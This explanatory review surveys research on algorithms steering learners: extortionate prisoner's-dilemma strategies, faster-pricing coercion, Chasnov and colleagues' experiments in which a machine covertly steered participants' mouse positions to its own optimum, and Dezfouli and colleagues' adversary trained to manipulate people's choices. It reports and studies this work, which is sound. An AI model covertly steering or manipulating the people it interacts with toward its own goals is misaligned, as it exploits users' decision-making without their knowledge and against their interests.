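Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best plan against a mean-based learner, and *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) restates the problem as whether a reasonably fast algorithm exists. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show that, for a broad class of these learners and under the usual assumption that P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best plan in every game. This is weak protection for a learner, because the theorem covers only near-perfect exploitation in the worst cases,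 in games whose number of actions can grow with the number of rounds. A simple plan can still exploit a learner, as the two-step plan that earned 900 above did.

Not knowing the learner is a bigger obstacle. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier result that an optimiser who doesn't know a mean-based learner's payoffs may need a number of rounds exponential in the number of its own actions to find even an approximately optimal commitment. The paper proves that in a large set of games, and for certain classes of learner, an accurate simulator of the learner reduces this to a polynomial number. A good predictive model of a person could therefore replace a great deal of trial and error on that person. But an optimiser who relies on predictions of the learner's payoffs can't in general guarantee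 both a near-Stackelberg result when the predictions are accurate and low regret when they are wrong.

Adding more learners can hurt or help the optimiser. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the optimiser gets less than its Stackelberg value. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that an optimiser who keeps changing its behaviour can still manipulate several learners even when each has no swap regret. Their example is a marketplace owner facing sellers who each run a pricing algorithm. They construct algorithms that prevent this manipulation if all the sellers use them, but these have to compute a Nash equilibrium every round, and the paper proves that this burden is unavoidable for games in general.

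*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) studies learners with private information, and Hartline notes that they need a stronger guarantee than no swap regret. Recent work has made one such guarantee practical. According to *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026), full swap regret is computationally infeasible to minimize in richer games, but a 2025 paper found efficient algorithms for a variant called profile swap regret.

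All these ceilings apply to an optimiser that can't react to the learner's action within the round, but the bar machine can. If a learner counts the machine's reaction as part of what each action earns, a fixed rule is a stable environment, and any no-regret learner will converge on the best response to it. Low swap regret doesn't protect the person in that case, and it makes them easier to steer. Zrnic and colleagues include the reaction when they define regret for people facing a fast decision-maker, whereas Deng and colleagues hold the other side's moves fixed. Both papers use the term "no-regret", but whether the learner is safe depends on which definition applies.

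### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A leader that can only react a round later can still commit to a rule. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found a family of such rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, called zero-determinant strategies, that fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores whatever the opponent does.

In the usual version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players score 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector scores 5 while the cooperator scores 0. A player's surplus is their score above the 1 they would get from mutual defection. Press and Dyson's best-known example makes the extortioner's average surplus three times the opponent's. The rule uses only the result of the previous round.

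| Last round (extortioner, opponent) | Scores | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Extortioner's surplus minus three times the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 11/13 | −4 |
| Cooperated, defected | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −13 |
| Defected, cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/26 | 7 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The proof compares the extortioner's chance of cooperating next with what it has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation the change is 11/13 − 1, or −4/26. In the other rows it is −13/26, 7/26 and 0. Each change is that row's entry in the last column divided by 26. Over a long game the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so the changes average out to zero. The last column must then average zero, which means that the extortioner's surplus is three times the opponent's.

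Every point the opponent gains now brings the extortioner three. The best the opponent can do is to cooperate always. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and the scores come to about 3.73 and 1.91. An opponent who adjusts its play bit by bit to raise its own score will tend to climb towards this outcome, without the extortioner knowing anything about how it learns. (Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, belongs to the same family with a factor of one, so that both players end up with equal scores.)

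An opponent who understands the extortioner's strategy can refuse to give in by always defecting. Both players then soon score 1 a round, which is 0.91 less for the opponent and 2.73 less for the extortioner than if the opponent had given in. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if the extortioner might respond by offering a better factor. Against a program that will never change its rule, refusing only loses points, so the outcome depends on which player can commit to a strategy.

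The exact relation also requires that only the scores count toward the players' payoffs. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, add a psychological cost for players who act against their own values, which the other player can't see. They prove that zero-determinant strategies then no longer exist. But under some conditions, including a large difference between the cost of cooperating against one's values and the cost of defecting against them, a player can still enforce an inequality, such as always scoring more than the opponent.

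### Faster prices

Shops that set prices by algorithm face both situations, since a fast shop can either follow its rival or commit to a rule. Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 12 units, minus two for every pound it charges, plus one for every pound its rival charges. Each shop's most profitable price is then £3 plus a quarter of its rival's price. At the Nash equilibrium, each charges £4 and earns £32. If they colluded, each would charge £6 and earn £36.

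Suppose the first shop changes its price once a week, while the second uses software that reprices constantly. If the software always picks the most profitable price at that moment, the slow shop is the leader. It knows that its rival will follow part of any increase, so it charges about £4.29, and the fast shop charges £4.07. The slow shop makes a profit of £32.14 and the fast shop £33.15. Both gain, but the follower earns more, which is common when firms compete on price. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, 2023) reports that online retailers differ in how often they change prices, and shows that this can raise prices above the ordinary competitive level without collusion.

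The fast shop can do better still by giving up some flexibility. Suppose its software always charges £1 less than the rival. The slow shop can no longer win customers by cutting its price, because the gap stays the same, and its best response is to charge £5.50. The fast shop then charges £4.50 and earns £38.25, more than its share under collusion. The slow shop earns £30.25, less than at the Nash equilibrium, although it has responded optimally. Brown and MacKay analyse this kind of pricing in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*. In their model, a firm with a faster algorithm and some ability to commit raises prices substantially against a rival that only maximises short-run profit. The firm can earn more than its share of collusive profits, and consumers can be worse off than under collusion.

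This kind of coercion is hard to detect from prices. Hartline reviews a proposal to treat a seller as competitive if its prices show vanishing swap regret. Suppose a regulator calculated each shop's regret in the example while holding the other shop's price fixed. The fast shop could have earned only £0.03 more by charging £4.38, so it would look almost perfectly competitive. The slow shop would appear to have missed out on £3.78 by not charging £4.13, so the regulator would suspect the wrong shop.

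### What the theorems assume about the follower

Most of these results depend on a follower who improves its own payoff and takes the leader's behaviour as given. Srisawad and colleagues use an especially strong version of this assumption, in which the follower considers only the current round, so each reply to an offer reveals which of two bundles it prefers. With two goods to trade, the leader can choose its offers so that each reply cuts the range of possible preferences roughly in half. A follower who recognised this could turn down a decent offer early to get better ones later, and the leader would then learn the wrong preferences. The slow shop might likewise accept a few bad weeks if it expected its rival to drop the rule.

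People also depart from the theory without being strategic about it. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, argue for modelling people with prospect theory, in which they judge outcomes against a reference point and give losses more weight than gains. A typical estimate of that weight is 2.25. A worker who felt tiredness as a loss and pay as a gain would then count £64 worth of tiredness as £144, and the £70 contract that was supposed to secure eight hours' work would get none. (The paper simulates such players and doesn't claim to predict what real people do.)

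A leader that calculates its rule from an assumed cost function would get this wrong, but one that uses trial and error, as the bar machine does, would discover that it takes more money. Trial and error still works with a loss-averse person as long as their responses stay consistent. It becomes unreliable if the reference point moves with experience. A worker who received £150 last week may judge this week's offer against it, and the leader is then learning about preferences that its own earlier offers have changed.

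## The experiments in which a machine steered people to its own optimum

A machine that learns its rule by trial and error needs people to respond consistently enough for one trial to guide the next. In 2020 Chasnov and colleagues tested whether strangers on the internet respond that consistently. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and ran three experiments with the bar task. The experiments used the same screen, instructions and two cost functions, and differed only in how the machine adapted. Their 2023 preprint reports 20 people in each experiment, and nobody took part in more than one.

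Each trial began with an instruction to move the cursor to a random position, which also served as an attention check. The participant then tried to keep the bar small until the time ran out. The experiment on the machine's speed had 14 trials of 40 seconds, and the other two had 20 trials of 20 seconds. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality* (Chasnov, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, reports that neither side had access to the other's cost function, but that the machine received the mouse position 60 times a second.

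### Changing the machine's speed

In the first experiment the machine used gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly took a step in whichever direction lowered its own cost. With this machine's cost function, each step amounts to

$$m \leftarrow m+\alpha(h-m),$$

so every sixtieth of a second the machine closed a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between its number and the mouse position. The fraction $\alpha$ is its adaptation rate. Participants met seven rates (0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1) in random order, twice each. At a rate of 0.003 the machine needs almost four seconds to close half the gap, and at 0.1 it needs about a ninth of a second. At 1 it is the copying machine. At 0 it doesn't adapt at all, and the program simply held the number at −0.2.

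Someone who had found the low point once might have returned to it from memory. To prevent this, the program swapped left and right at random, which moved the low point to the other side of the window on some trials. Each person did one trial at every rate in each orientation.

The outcome moved from the Nash equilibrium at the slow end to the person-led Stackelberg equilibrium at the fast end, as the theory predicts. The preprint's t-values show how close people came to these equilibria. A t-value is the number of standard errors between an average and a reference value. The standard error is the likely size of the error in the average. With the copying machine, the average mouse position was 21.2 standard errors above −0.2 and 0.7 below +0.2, so it was about 0.19. The same calculation gives an average position of −0.18 with the machine that stood still.

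Both of these machines give the person a fixed curve to explore, so the two results show that people can find the bottom of an invisible curve within 40 seconds, with an average error of about a hundredth of the window's width. The results don't show steering, but steering depends on this ability, because no rule could reliably move people who stopped at random places on the curve.

For the intermediate rates, Chasnov and colleagues simulated a person who makes a small move, lets the machine take several steps, compares the costs and then moves in the better direction. The simulation reproduced the gradual shift from one equilibrium to the other. The real participants must have accounted for at least some of the machine's reaction, since people who ignored it would have stayed at the Nash equilibrium.

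### A machine that predicts reactions

In the second experiment the machine followed a rule $m=Lh$, starting with $L=1$, and tried to improve the slope $L$ by finding out how the person reacts to its number. It ran trials in pairs, with 20 seconds of $m=Lh$ followed by 20 seconds of $m=Lh+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small constant. It took the median mouse position and the median number from each trial, and divided the change in the mouse position by the change in the number. It then adopted the slope that would be best for it if the person kept reacting in that way.

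Suppose the person responds optimally and $\delta$ is 0.1. With the plain copying rule they settle at 0.2, where the machine's number is also 0.2. With the constant added they settle at 0.183, and the number is 0.283. The person has moved 0.017 to the left while the number has risen by 0.083, so the machine's estimate is a reaction of −0.2 for each unit of its number. Writing $R$ for this estimate, the machine's new slope is

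$$L=\frac{1-2R}{1-R},$$

which gives 1.17. Further pairs of trials would take the slope to 1.26 and 1.30, and eventually to about 1.35.

At that point neither side has a reason to change, and the outcome is a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. A conjecture is a player's estimate of how the other player will react. In this equilibrium, each player responds optimally given its conjecture, and each conjecture matches how the other player actually reacts. In the bar game, the equilibrium is at $h=0.276$ and $m=0.373$.

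At this equilibrium, the person's cost has fallen from 0.080 to 0.060, while the machine's has risen from 0.020 to 0.043. The machine's cost more than doubles even though it repeatedly chooses the slope that its estimate implies is best. This happens because the machine estimates how people react to its number, but the best slope depends on how they react to its rule. At the first update, a slope of 1.17 would lower the machine's cost from 0.0200 to 0.0195 if the person kept moving 0.2 to the left for each unit of the number. But the new slope gives the person a new curve to explore, with its low point at 0.244, and when they go there, the machine's cost rises to 0.0305.

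The participants behaved much as this analysis predicts. The preprint reports that the slopes shifted significantly from their starting value towards the consistent equilibrium, but the actions did not shift significantly. The machine's estimates of people's reactions didn't differ significantly from the theoretical values in any round, and costs fell for the person and rose for the machine. An adaptive machine with a model of the person can therefore do worse than one that just copies the mouse.

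### A machine that compares slopes

The third experiment began with the copying rule too, and also used trials in pairs, but the machine now tested the slope directly. It applied $m=Lh$ in one trial and $m=(L+\Delta)h$ in the next, where $\Delta$ is a small increase in the slope. It recorded its own median cost in each trial and then updated the slope by

$$L \leftarrow L-2\times\frac{\text{cost with slope }L+\Delta\;-\;\text{cost with slope }L}{\Delta}.$$

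If the steeper rule costs more, the slope goes down, and if it costs less, the slope goes up. This is gradient descent again, applied to the machine's rule instead of its number. (The technical name is policy gradient.)

If the person responds optimally and $\Delta$ is 0.01, the machine's cost is 0.0200 at a slope of 1 and 0.0206 at a slope of 1.01. The difference divided by 0.01 is about 0.06, and the machine lowers the slope by twice that, from 1 to 0.88. The next pair of trials gives a quotient of 0.054 and a slope of about 0.77. The steps get smaller as the cost curve flattens, and by the tenth pair the slope would be roughly 0.47, close to the $\tfrac{5}{11}$ (0.4545) that makes the machine's optimum the person's best response.

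The two learning machines start from the same rule and then move in opposite directions. Theory predicts these costs for a person who responds optimally.

| Machine | Slope | Person's position | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at the start | 1 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Predicts reactions, after one update | 1.17 | 0.244 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| Predicts reactions, eventually | 1.35 | 0.276 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
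| Compares slopes, after one update | 0.88 | 0.161 | 0.086 | 0.013 |
| Compares slopes, eventually | 0.45 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The machine that compares slopes never estimates the person's cost function, or even their reactions. Chasnov points out that the method works from the machine's observations of its own cost, and describes it as "especially effective for the machine". The machine must also measure the person's mouse position at every moment, because the rule $m=Lh$ uses it. It needs the location of its own optimum too, because every rule it tries passes through that point and only the slope is left to learn.

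The method worked on real people. The t-values imply that the average mouse position moved from 0.17 in the first round to 0.04 in the last, about three-quarters of the way to the machine's optimum at 0. The machine's average cost fell from about 0.019 to 0.004. This took ten pairs of trials, or less than seven minutes of play.

Participants left five comments after this experiment, and none mentioned anything on the screen reacting to them. One comment was just "NA", one person wrote that they liked the task, and another wrote that it took too long. Five optional comments can't establish that people failed to notice the steering.

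(The preprint includes code for simulating this experiment. As printed, it gives the machine the person's cost to minimise instead of its own, which would drive the slope up from 1. The preprint's step-by-step protocol has the correct cost.)

### Other explanations and repeat experiments

The machine's optimum in this experiment was at $h=0$, the middle of the browser window. A bored participant who left the mouse in the middle would therefore look like one the machine had steered, and swapping left and right wouldn't tell them apart.

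The slopes are good evidence against this explanation. The average slope fell from 1 to about 0.53, which could only have happened systematically if people were still responding to the slope. With the mouse at 0, every slope gives the machine the same cost. If people had simply drifted to the middle, the two slopes the machine compared would have had equal costs, and it would have stopped changing them.

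Chasnov and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a starting slope of 0. An optimal person then begins at −0.133, to the left of the machine's optimum, and the machine has to raise its slope instead of lowering it. With 20 participants, the middle half of the actions included the machine's optimum from the fifth round to the tenth, and the middle half of the slopes reached the predicted value. This helps rule out a general drift to one side during the session, because people had to move right in this version and left in the original.

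Another repeat gave the machine nine different optima, one for each combination of −0.1, 0 and +0.1 for the mouse position and the hidden number. These require quite different rules. For an optimum at (−0.1, 0.1), the right slope is 0, since a fixed number of 0.1 already brings the person to −0.1. An optimum with the mouse at +0.1 requires a slope of about 0.71. The preprint reports that the middle half of the actions included the machine's optimum in the last three rounds. Six of the nine optima were off-centre, so this is the best direct test of whether the machine can move people away from the middle. But with only 18 participants, or two per optimum if evenly divided, the sample is too small to show how reliably the method reaches any one of them.

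The last set of repeats replaced the person's cost function in all three experiments with a curved one,

$$c_H=1-2(1-h)^{0.175}(h+1.1m)^{0.5},$$

and restricted the mouse to values between 0.2 and 0.8. (The form is adapted from the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists use to describe production and preferences.) The Nash equilibrium was now at a mouse position of 0.590, the person-led equilibrium at 0.429 and the consistent equilibrium at 0.392. For the comparison of slopes, the machine's cost was the squared distance from the point (0.5, 0.5). Chasnov and colleagues report the same three shifts as before, with 20 people in each experiment.

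These repeats show that the method doesn't depend on the quadratic costs of the original game, although the machine's target of 0.5 was again in the middle of the range. The preprint's table of test results doesn't include the repeats, so the evidence for them consists of plotted distributions.

### What the statistics establish

Chasnov and colleagues tested whether the averages in the last round differed from the machine's optimum. The P-values were 0.07 for the mouse position, 0.06 for the machine's number and 0.07 for its cost. A P-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true average were exactly at the optimum. All three were above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, so the researchers reported no significant difference.

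This doesn't show that people reached the optimum. Taking the sample to be ten people (for reasons given below), the 95% confidence interval for the average mouse position runs from just below 0 to about 0.09. The data are therefore compatible with people stopping, on average, exactly at the machine's optimum or almost halfway between it and the person-led equilibrium. To show that the average was close to the optimum, the researchers would have needed to choose a margin around the optimum in advance and show that the whole interval lay within it.

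The test on the machine's cost has another problem. This cost can never be negative, so its average can be zero only if every value is zero. The values varied, so the average must have been above zero. The P-value of 0.07 means only that the sample was too small for this test to detect the difference from zero.

The final slopes differed significantly from $\tfrac{5}{11}$ (P = 0.01). Part of the difference is expected, because the machine's slope would be about 0.47 in the tenth round even with a perfectly consistent person. The rest could come from noise in people's responses. A slope of 0.53 still brings an optimal person to 0.03.

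The preprint also reports a sample size that doesn't match its results for the comparison of slopes. It gives 20 people for this experiment and, consistent with that, 19 degrees of freedom for every test. Besides t-values, the table lists effect sizes, which divide the same gap by the spread between observations instead of by the standard error. The ratio of t-value to effect size therefore depends only on the number of observations. In the experiment on predicting reactions, the ratio is about 4.36, the square root of 19, which fits 20 people if the spread is calculated in one of the two standard ways. In the comparison of slopes, it is almost exactly 3 in row after row, which implies ten observations by the same calculation, or nine if the spread was calculated the other way.

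The P-values also suggest a sample of fewer than 20. A t-value of 3.3 with 19 degrees of freedom gives a P-value of 0.004, which would round to 0.00. The table instead lists 0.01, which fits a sample of nine or ten. The published table doesn't show whether fewer people took part or the analysis left some out. Chasnov and colleagues have made the data and analysis scripts public on Code Ocean, a platform for rerunning research code, so counting the participants in those files should answer the question.

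The final mouse position was not significantly different from the machine's optimum partly because there were few observations. If 20 people had produced the same average and spread, the gap would have had a P-value of about 0.007.

The evidence that the machine steered people is much stronger than the evidence that it brought them exactly to its optimum. In the last round, the average mouse position was 7.5 standard errors below the person-led equilibrium where people had started, and the machine's average cost was 6.3 standard errors below its cost at that equilibrium. Differences that large are convincing even with ten people. It is reasonable to conclude that the machine brought people most of the way to its optimum and cut its own cost by nearly four-fifths.

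(In the experiment on speed the ratio is about 6.3, which implies some 40 observations. The analysis seems to have counted each person's two trials at a given rate separately, although two trials by the same person aren't independent. The gaps between the slow and fast machines are far too large for this to change the result.)

### What happens when the display changes

Isa and colleagues studied the effect of the machine's adaptation rate in a larger game, in which the person moved the mouse in two directions and the machine set two hidden numbers. Participants played 25-second trials at five adaptation rates between 0 and 1, in random order, and the researchers analyzed the last five seconds of each trial. The Nash equilibrium was at (−0.25, −0.25) on the screen, the person-led equilibrium was at (0.25, 0.25), and the machine's optimum was halfway between them, at (0, 0).

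People who saw their current cost as the size of a circle were near the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted at a rate of 0.001 and near the person-led equilibrium at 0.1. At 0.01 they were close to (0, 0), and the machine's cost was close to zero. So a machine can steer real people through its adaptation rate alone. This worked less well with the grid of shaded dots, where people stayed closer to the Nash equilibrium. Their own cost was higher at 0.01 than at 0.001, whereas with the circle it had been lower. The machine's cost was higher at every rate than it had been with the circle.

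It isn't clear how much of this change was due to the dots. The program took 60 samples a second with the circle but 24 with the grid. According to the algorithm in the paper, the machine updates once per sample, so at the same nominal rate it would adapt two and a half times more slowly in real time with the grid. At a rate of 0.01, for example, it would take 2.9 seconds to close half the gap with the grid, compared with 1.1 with the circle. A slower machine brings people closer to the Nash equilibrium whatever the display shows.

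The fairest comparison is at a rate of 1, where the machine catches up in a single update in both versions. Isa and colleagues describe the shift towards the Nash equilibrium as general, which suggests that the dots had some effect of their own, but they report medians without test statistics. One group was also told to keep a circle small and the other to keep a colour light, and people may be better at judging size than shade. The evidence on speed is better than the evidence on displays because each participant was tested at all five speeds on the same screen.

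### How far the results reach

The experiments on learned rules used one mouse direction and one hidden number, so the machine never had to learn more than one slope. With two directions and two numbers there are four slopes, and testing each one separately takes five trials per update instead of two. Isa and colleagues simulated their game with 64 actions for the person and 128 for the machine. A game of that size has 8,192 slopes, and testing them one by one in 20-second trials would take about 45 hours per update. A machine could save time by varying many slopes at once, but it would have to separate their effects using noisier results.

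The participants were also easier to learn about than most people, because everyone in a given experiment had the same cost function, it never changed, and the screen continuously displayed its current value. People's own goals differ and may change from day to day, which would make them harder for a machine to learn. Because their pay was fixed, participants had no financial reason to resist a rule that was bad for them or to spend a few trials working out what the machine was doing. Ten minutes was also too short to show whether they would eventually figure it out.

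Chasnov explains that the costs were chosen so that each learning method would lead to a single stable equilibrium. This allows a clean test of the theory, but it also means the machine always faced a game in which steering should work. The experiments confirm that a machine can find a suitable rule when one exists. They don't test what people do in situations where the theory says steering is limited, such as when the person can leave.

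## People against computer strategies in repeated choice games

Participants in the bar task got a flat fee, couldn't see their opponent and could slide the mouse gradually towards the low point. In a repeated choice game, a person picks one of two buttons, sees what the other player did and usually earns money each round. The optimal response to an extortionate program in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate every time, but many people refuse to, even though they earn less.

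### Refusing an extortioner

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) describes an experiment in which 60 first-year biology students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg played 60 rounds against computer programs. The payoffs were those of the usual prisoner's dilemma at 10 cents a point, so mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents a round. The students didn't know how long the game would last and weren't told in the instructions whether they were playing a person or a computer.

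Half of the participants faced an extortionate program, which keeps its own surplus at a fixed multiple of the person's, and the other half faced a generous one. A generous program also ties the two players' payoffs together, but it measures them against the 30 cents paid for mutual cooperation and bears most of any shortfall. Both kinds came in a strong and a mild version. The strong extortionate program used the same factor of three as Press and Dyson's example, but its reactions to each result were twice as large.

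The programs' rules determine what a student could earn in the long run by always making the same choice. The table compares this with what happened in the strong versions, in cents per round. (The students' actual averages are calculated from their total earnings.)

| | Student always defects | Student always cooperates | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student against strong extortioner | 10.0 | 19.1 | 12.8 |
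| Strong extortioner | 10.0 | 37.3 | 19.2 |
| Student against strong generous program | 22.3 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| Strong generous program | 6.9 | 30.0 | 23.7 |

A student who switched from always defecting to always cooperating would gain about 9 cents a round against the extortioner and 8 cents against the generous program, so a student who cared only about money had slightly more reason to cooperate with the extortioner. But across both versions, students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% with generous ones. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, as the theory predicts, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

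Students facing the strong extortioner could have earned about €11.40 from the game but gave up about €3.80 of it. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment, in which people pay to reduce someone else's earnings. They estimate that when a student cooperated ten percentage points less often, the strong extortioner lost 2.9 cents a round and the student lost 1.1 cents.

A concern for fairness could explain why people would pay for this. The most profitable choice against a generous program also gives both players the same amount, but a student facing an extortioner earns the most only by accepting the most unequal outcome. More than half of the participants said in a questionnaire that equality had affected their decisions.

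The students may also have had too little time to learn that cooperating raises their payoff, since the programs choose partly at random. Hilbe and colleagues doubt this because the generous programs were just as complex, and cooperation with them rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortioners rose from 30% to 40%, which wasn't statistically significant.

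However, the generous program was easier to learn about than the extortionate one. After mutual defection, the strong generous program cooperates 36% of the time, so a student who keeps defecting still sees it cooperate. An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection. To end mutual defection, the student has to cooperate alone for at least one round, earn nothing, and find out that the program often cooperates afterwards.

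Habit is another possibility. Students cooperated 81% of the time when the program had just cooperated and 22% otherwise. Someone who mostly copies the other player's last move will defect often against an extortioner, whether or not they notice that the outcome is unfair.

### Giving in to a known computer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people need more time or more information. They split 256 students at Zhejiang University into eight groups of 32. Each group played either the strong extortioner or the strong generous program, for either 60 or 500 rounds. Half of the groups knew they were playing a fixed computer program, while the other half were told only that they had a fixed opponent.

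Among students who didn't know they were playing a computer, the generous program earned more than the extortioner, and this result was stronger in a 500-round game. Over that longer game, the students' cooperation with the extortioner fell. Among students who did know, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds.

The extortionate program outscored the generous one only in the long game against students who knew they were playing a computer. It averaged 2.94 points a round to the generous program's 2.26, while students cooperated with both about equally often (68% and 65%). The students' own average works out to about 1.65 points a round against the extortionate program, out of a possible 1.91, and about 2.75 against the generous one. In the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than the 3 points a round it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

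So time alone doesn't make people give in. People who know they are playing a computer may give in because they see no point in punishing a machine for being unfair, because they realise that it won't relent, or both. (A "fixed opponent" could just mean the same partner throughout, who might still change their mind.) The experiment can't separate these explanations, although they have different implications for other machines. If people give in because there is nobody to resent, they should give in more readily to any machine they recognise as one. But if they give in because the program is fixed, they might hold out longer against a machine that they know is adapting to them.

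People don't always cooperate more with machines. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which people became less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew that an AI was making decisions for someone else. In that situation, they could still blame the person behind the machine.

Extortion between people depends heavily on the game. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try it but succeed only in games where it is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation breaks down. Bargaining power matters too. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* compared players in a strong position, in a version of the game where players could be replaced. The 13 who became extortioners averaged 27.1 cents and the 16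 who didn't averaged 22.1, while the extortioners' partners got 16.1.

Punishing extortionate players doesn't necessarily make them more cooperative. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, partners retaliated at their own expense, but extortionate players didn't cooperate more as the game went on. These players earned less from the game itself than generous players did, and ended up with more only because of a €10 bonus.

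### People who lead learning algorithms

An extortionate program never changes its rule, but a learning algorithm keeps adjusting to what the person does, so the person can lead. Suppose two firms each decide how much to produce, the price in pounds is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. At the Nash equilibrium, each makes 4 units and earns £16. Now suppose a person runs one firm and always makes 6 units, while the other firm's algorithm plays the best response to the previous round. In the first round, the person earns only £12. The algorithm cuts its output to 3 in the next round, and from then on the person earns £18 per round and the algorithm £9.

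*Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2009) describes a large internet experiment in which people played a market game against a computer. The computer used one of five learning methods, and participants didn't know which. Two of the methods played the best response, either to the participant's last move or to the average of all their past moves (fictitious play). The other three were imitation, trial and error, and reinforcement learning, which favours actions that have paid well. The paper reports that participants often chose moves for their effect on what the computer would learn, which is called strategic teaching, and that they could exploit every method except imitation.

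The example with two firms suggests why imitation is different. Suppose the algorithm copies whichever firm earned more in the last round. As long as the price is above zero, that is the firm with the larger output. If the person produces 6, the algorithm also moves to 6, the price drops to zero and neither firm earns anything. A firm gains by leading only if the follower's best response is to produce less, and an imitator doesn't calculate a best response.

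People also beat learning algorithms in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) describes a 1967 study in which people playing against a program that used fictitious play earned substantially more than they could have guaranteed themselves. They did even better when the program remembered only the last five rounds. Fictitious play tends to make the same choice many times in a row, which makes it easy to predict.

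Randomness makes an algorithm harder to exploit, but it can also keep the algorithm from exploiting its opponent. Shachat and Swarthout paired people with two learning algorithms that choose partly at random. The algorithms were better than people at detecting when an opponent's choices had departed from equilibrium, but they changed their own choices too little to benefit. In six comparisons, they never earned significantly more than people in the same role, and in two they earned significantly less.

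In an experiment by Shachat and Swarthout, people didn't exploit a program until its choices were more than 15% away from equilibrium, but many then switched completely to the best response. A machine that steers people by changing their incentives may therefore get no reaction from a small change and a large reaction from a slightly bigger one.

An adaptive program isn't always easy to exploit. *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior* tested people against three kinds of computer defence, and they had the most trouble learning against the one that adapted. A person can steer an algorithm only if they can predict roughly how it will react.

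### An advantage built into the game

Sometimes the rules of a game favour one player, whichever side the machine is on. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi designed a game in which both players expect to earn the same at the Nash equilibrium, but one role is easier than the other. Each player has two actions, and in equilibrium randomises between them, choosing one two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. The action with the biggest possible prize is the more frequent choice in the easy role and the less frequent one in the hard role, where a player who keeps going for the prize becomes predictable.

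When 64 people played each other, only 15% of those in the hard role earned more than their opponent. They chose the action with the big prize 48% of the time in the first 100 rounds and 45% in the next 100, although the equilibrium calls for a third. (The paper's methods section gives two-thirds for this action, but that would make 48% too low, and the paper reports it as too high.)

Another 76 people played two algorithms, knowing that each opponent was a computer that adapted to their choices. One algorithm used fictitious play. The other, called the influence model, also estimated how its own past choices would affect what the person did next. People in the easy role again did better than those in the hard role. People in the easy role also scored more against fictitious play than against the influence model, while those in the hard role did about equally well against both.

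Griessinger and colleagues found no significant difference between people's performance against algorithms and against each other. They had set the algorithms to match the average human player, which makes this result less surprising. The experiment is good evidence that a player's role can matter more than the kind of opponent, but it can't show how people would do against an algorithm built to exploit them.

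### A program trained on human choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built an algorithm to steer people's choices. They first recorded people's choices in an ordinary version of a task and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice. The network keeps a running summary of the person's earlier choices and rewards.

The researchers then froze this network and used it as a simulated person to train a second program, the adversary, because training on real people would have been too slow. The adversary interacted with the simulated person repeatedly and got a reward whenever it produced the result the researchers wanted.

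In two of the three tasks, the adversary still used the first network when facing real people. The network no longer made choices, but it updated its summary after each choice the person made, and the adversary used that summary to decide what to do next.

In the choice task, people clicked on one of two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each click, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, and it aimed to get people to choose a target square. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time.

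They compared this with 50%, the rate if people chose both squares equally often. A simple schedule that rewards the target square early and the other square late might also beat 50%, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training added.

In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target repeatedly. Once the simulated person was likely to keep choosing the target, it placed rewards on the other square, where they would probably go unnoticed. If the simulated person chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. If a simulated person tended to return to the target after an unrewarded click on the other square, the adversary waited for such a click and put a reward on the other square in the next round.

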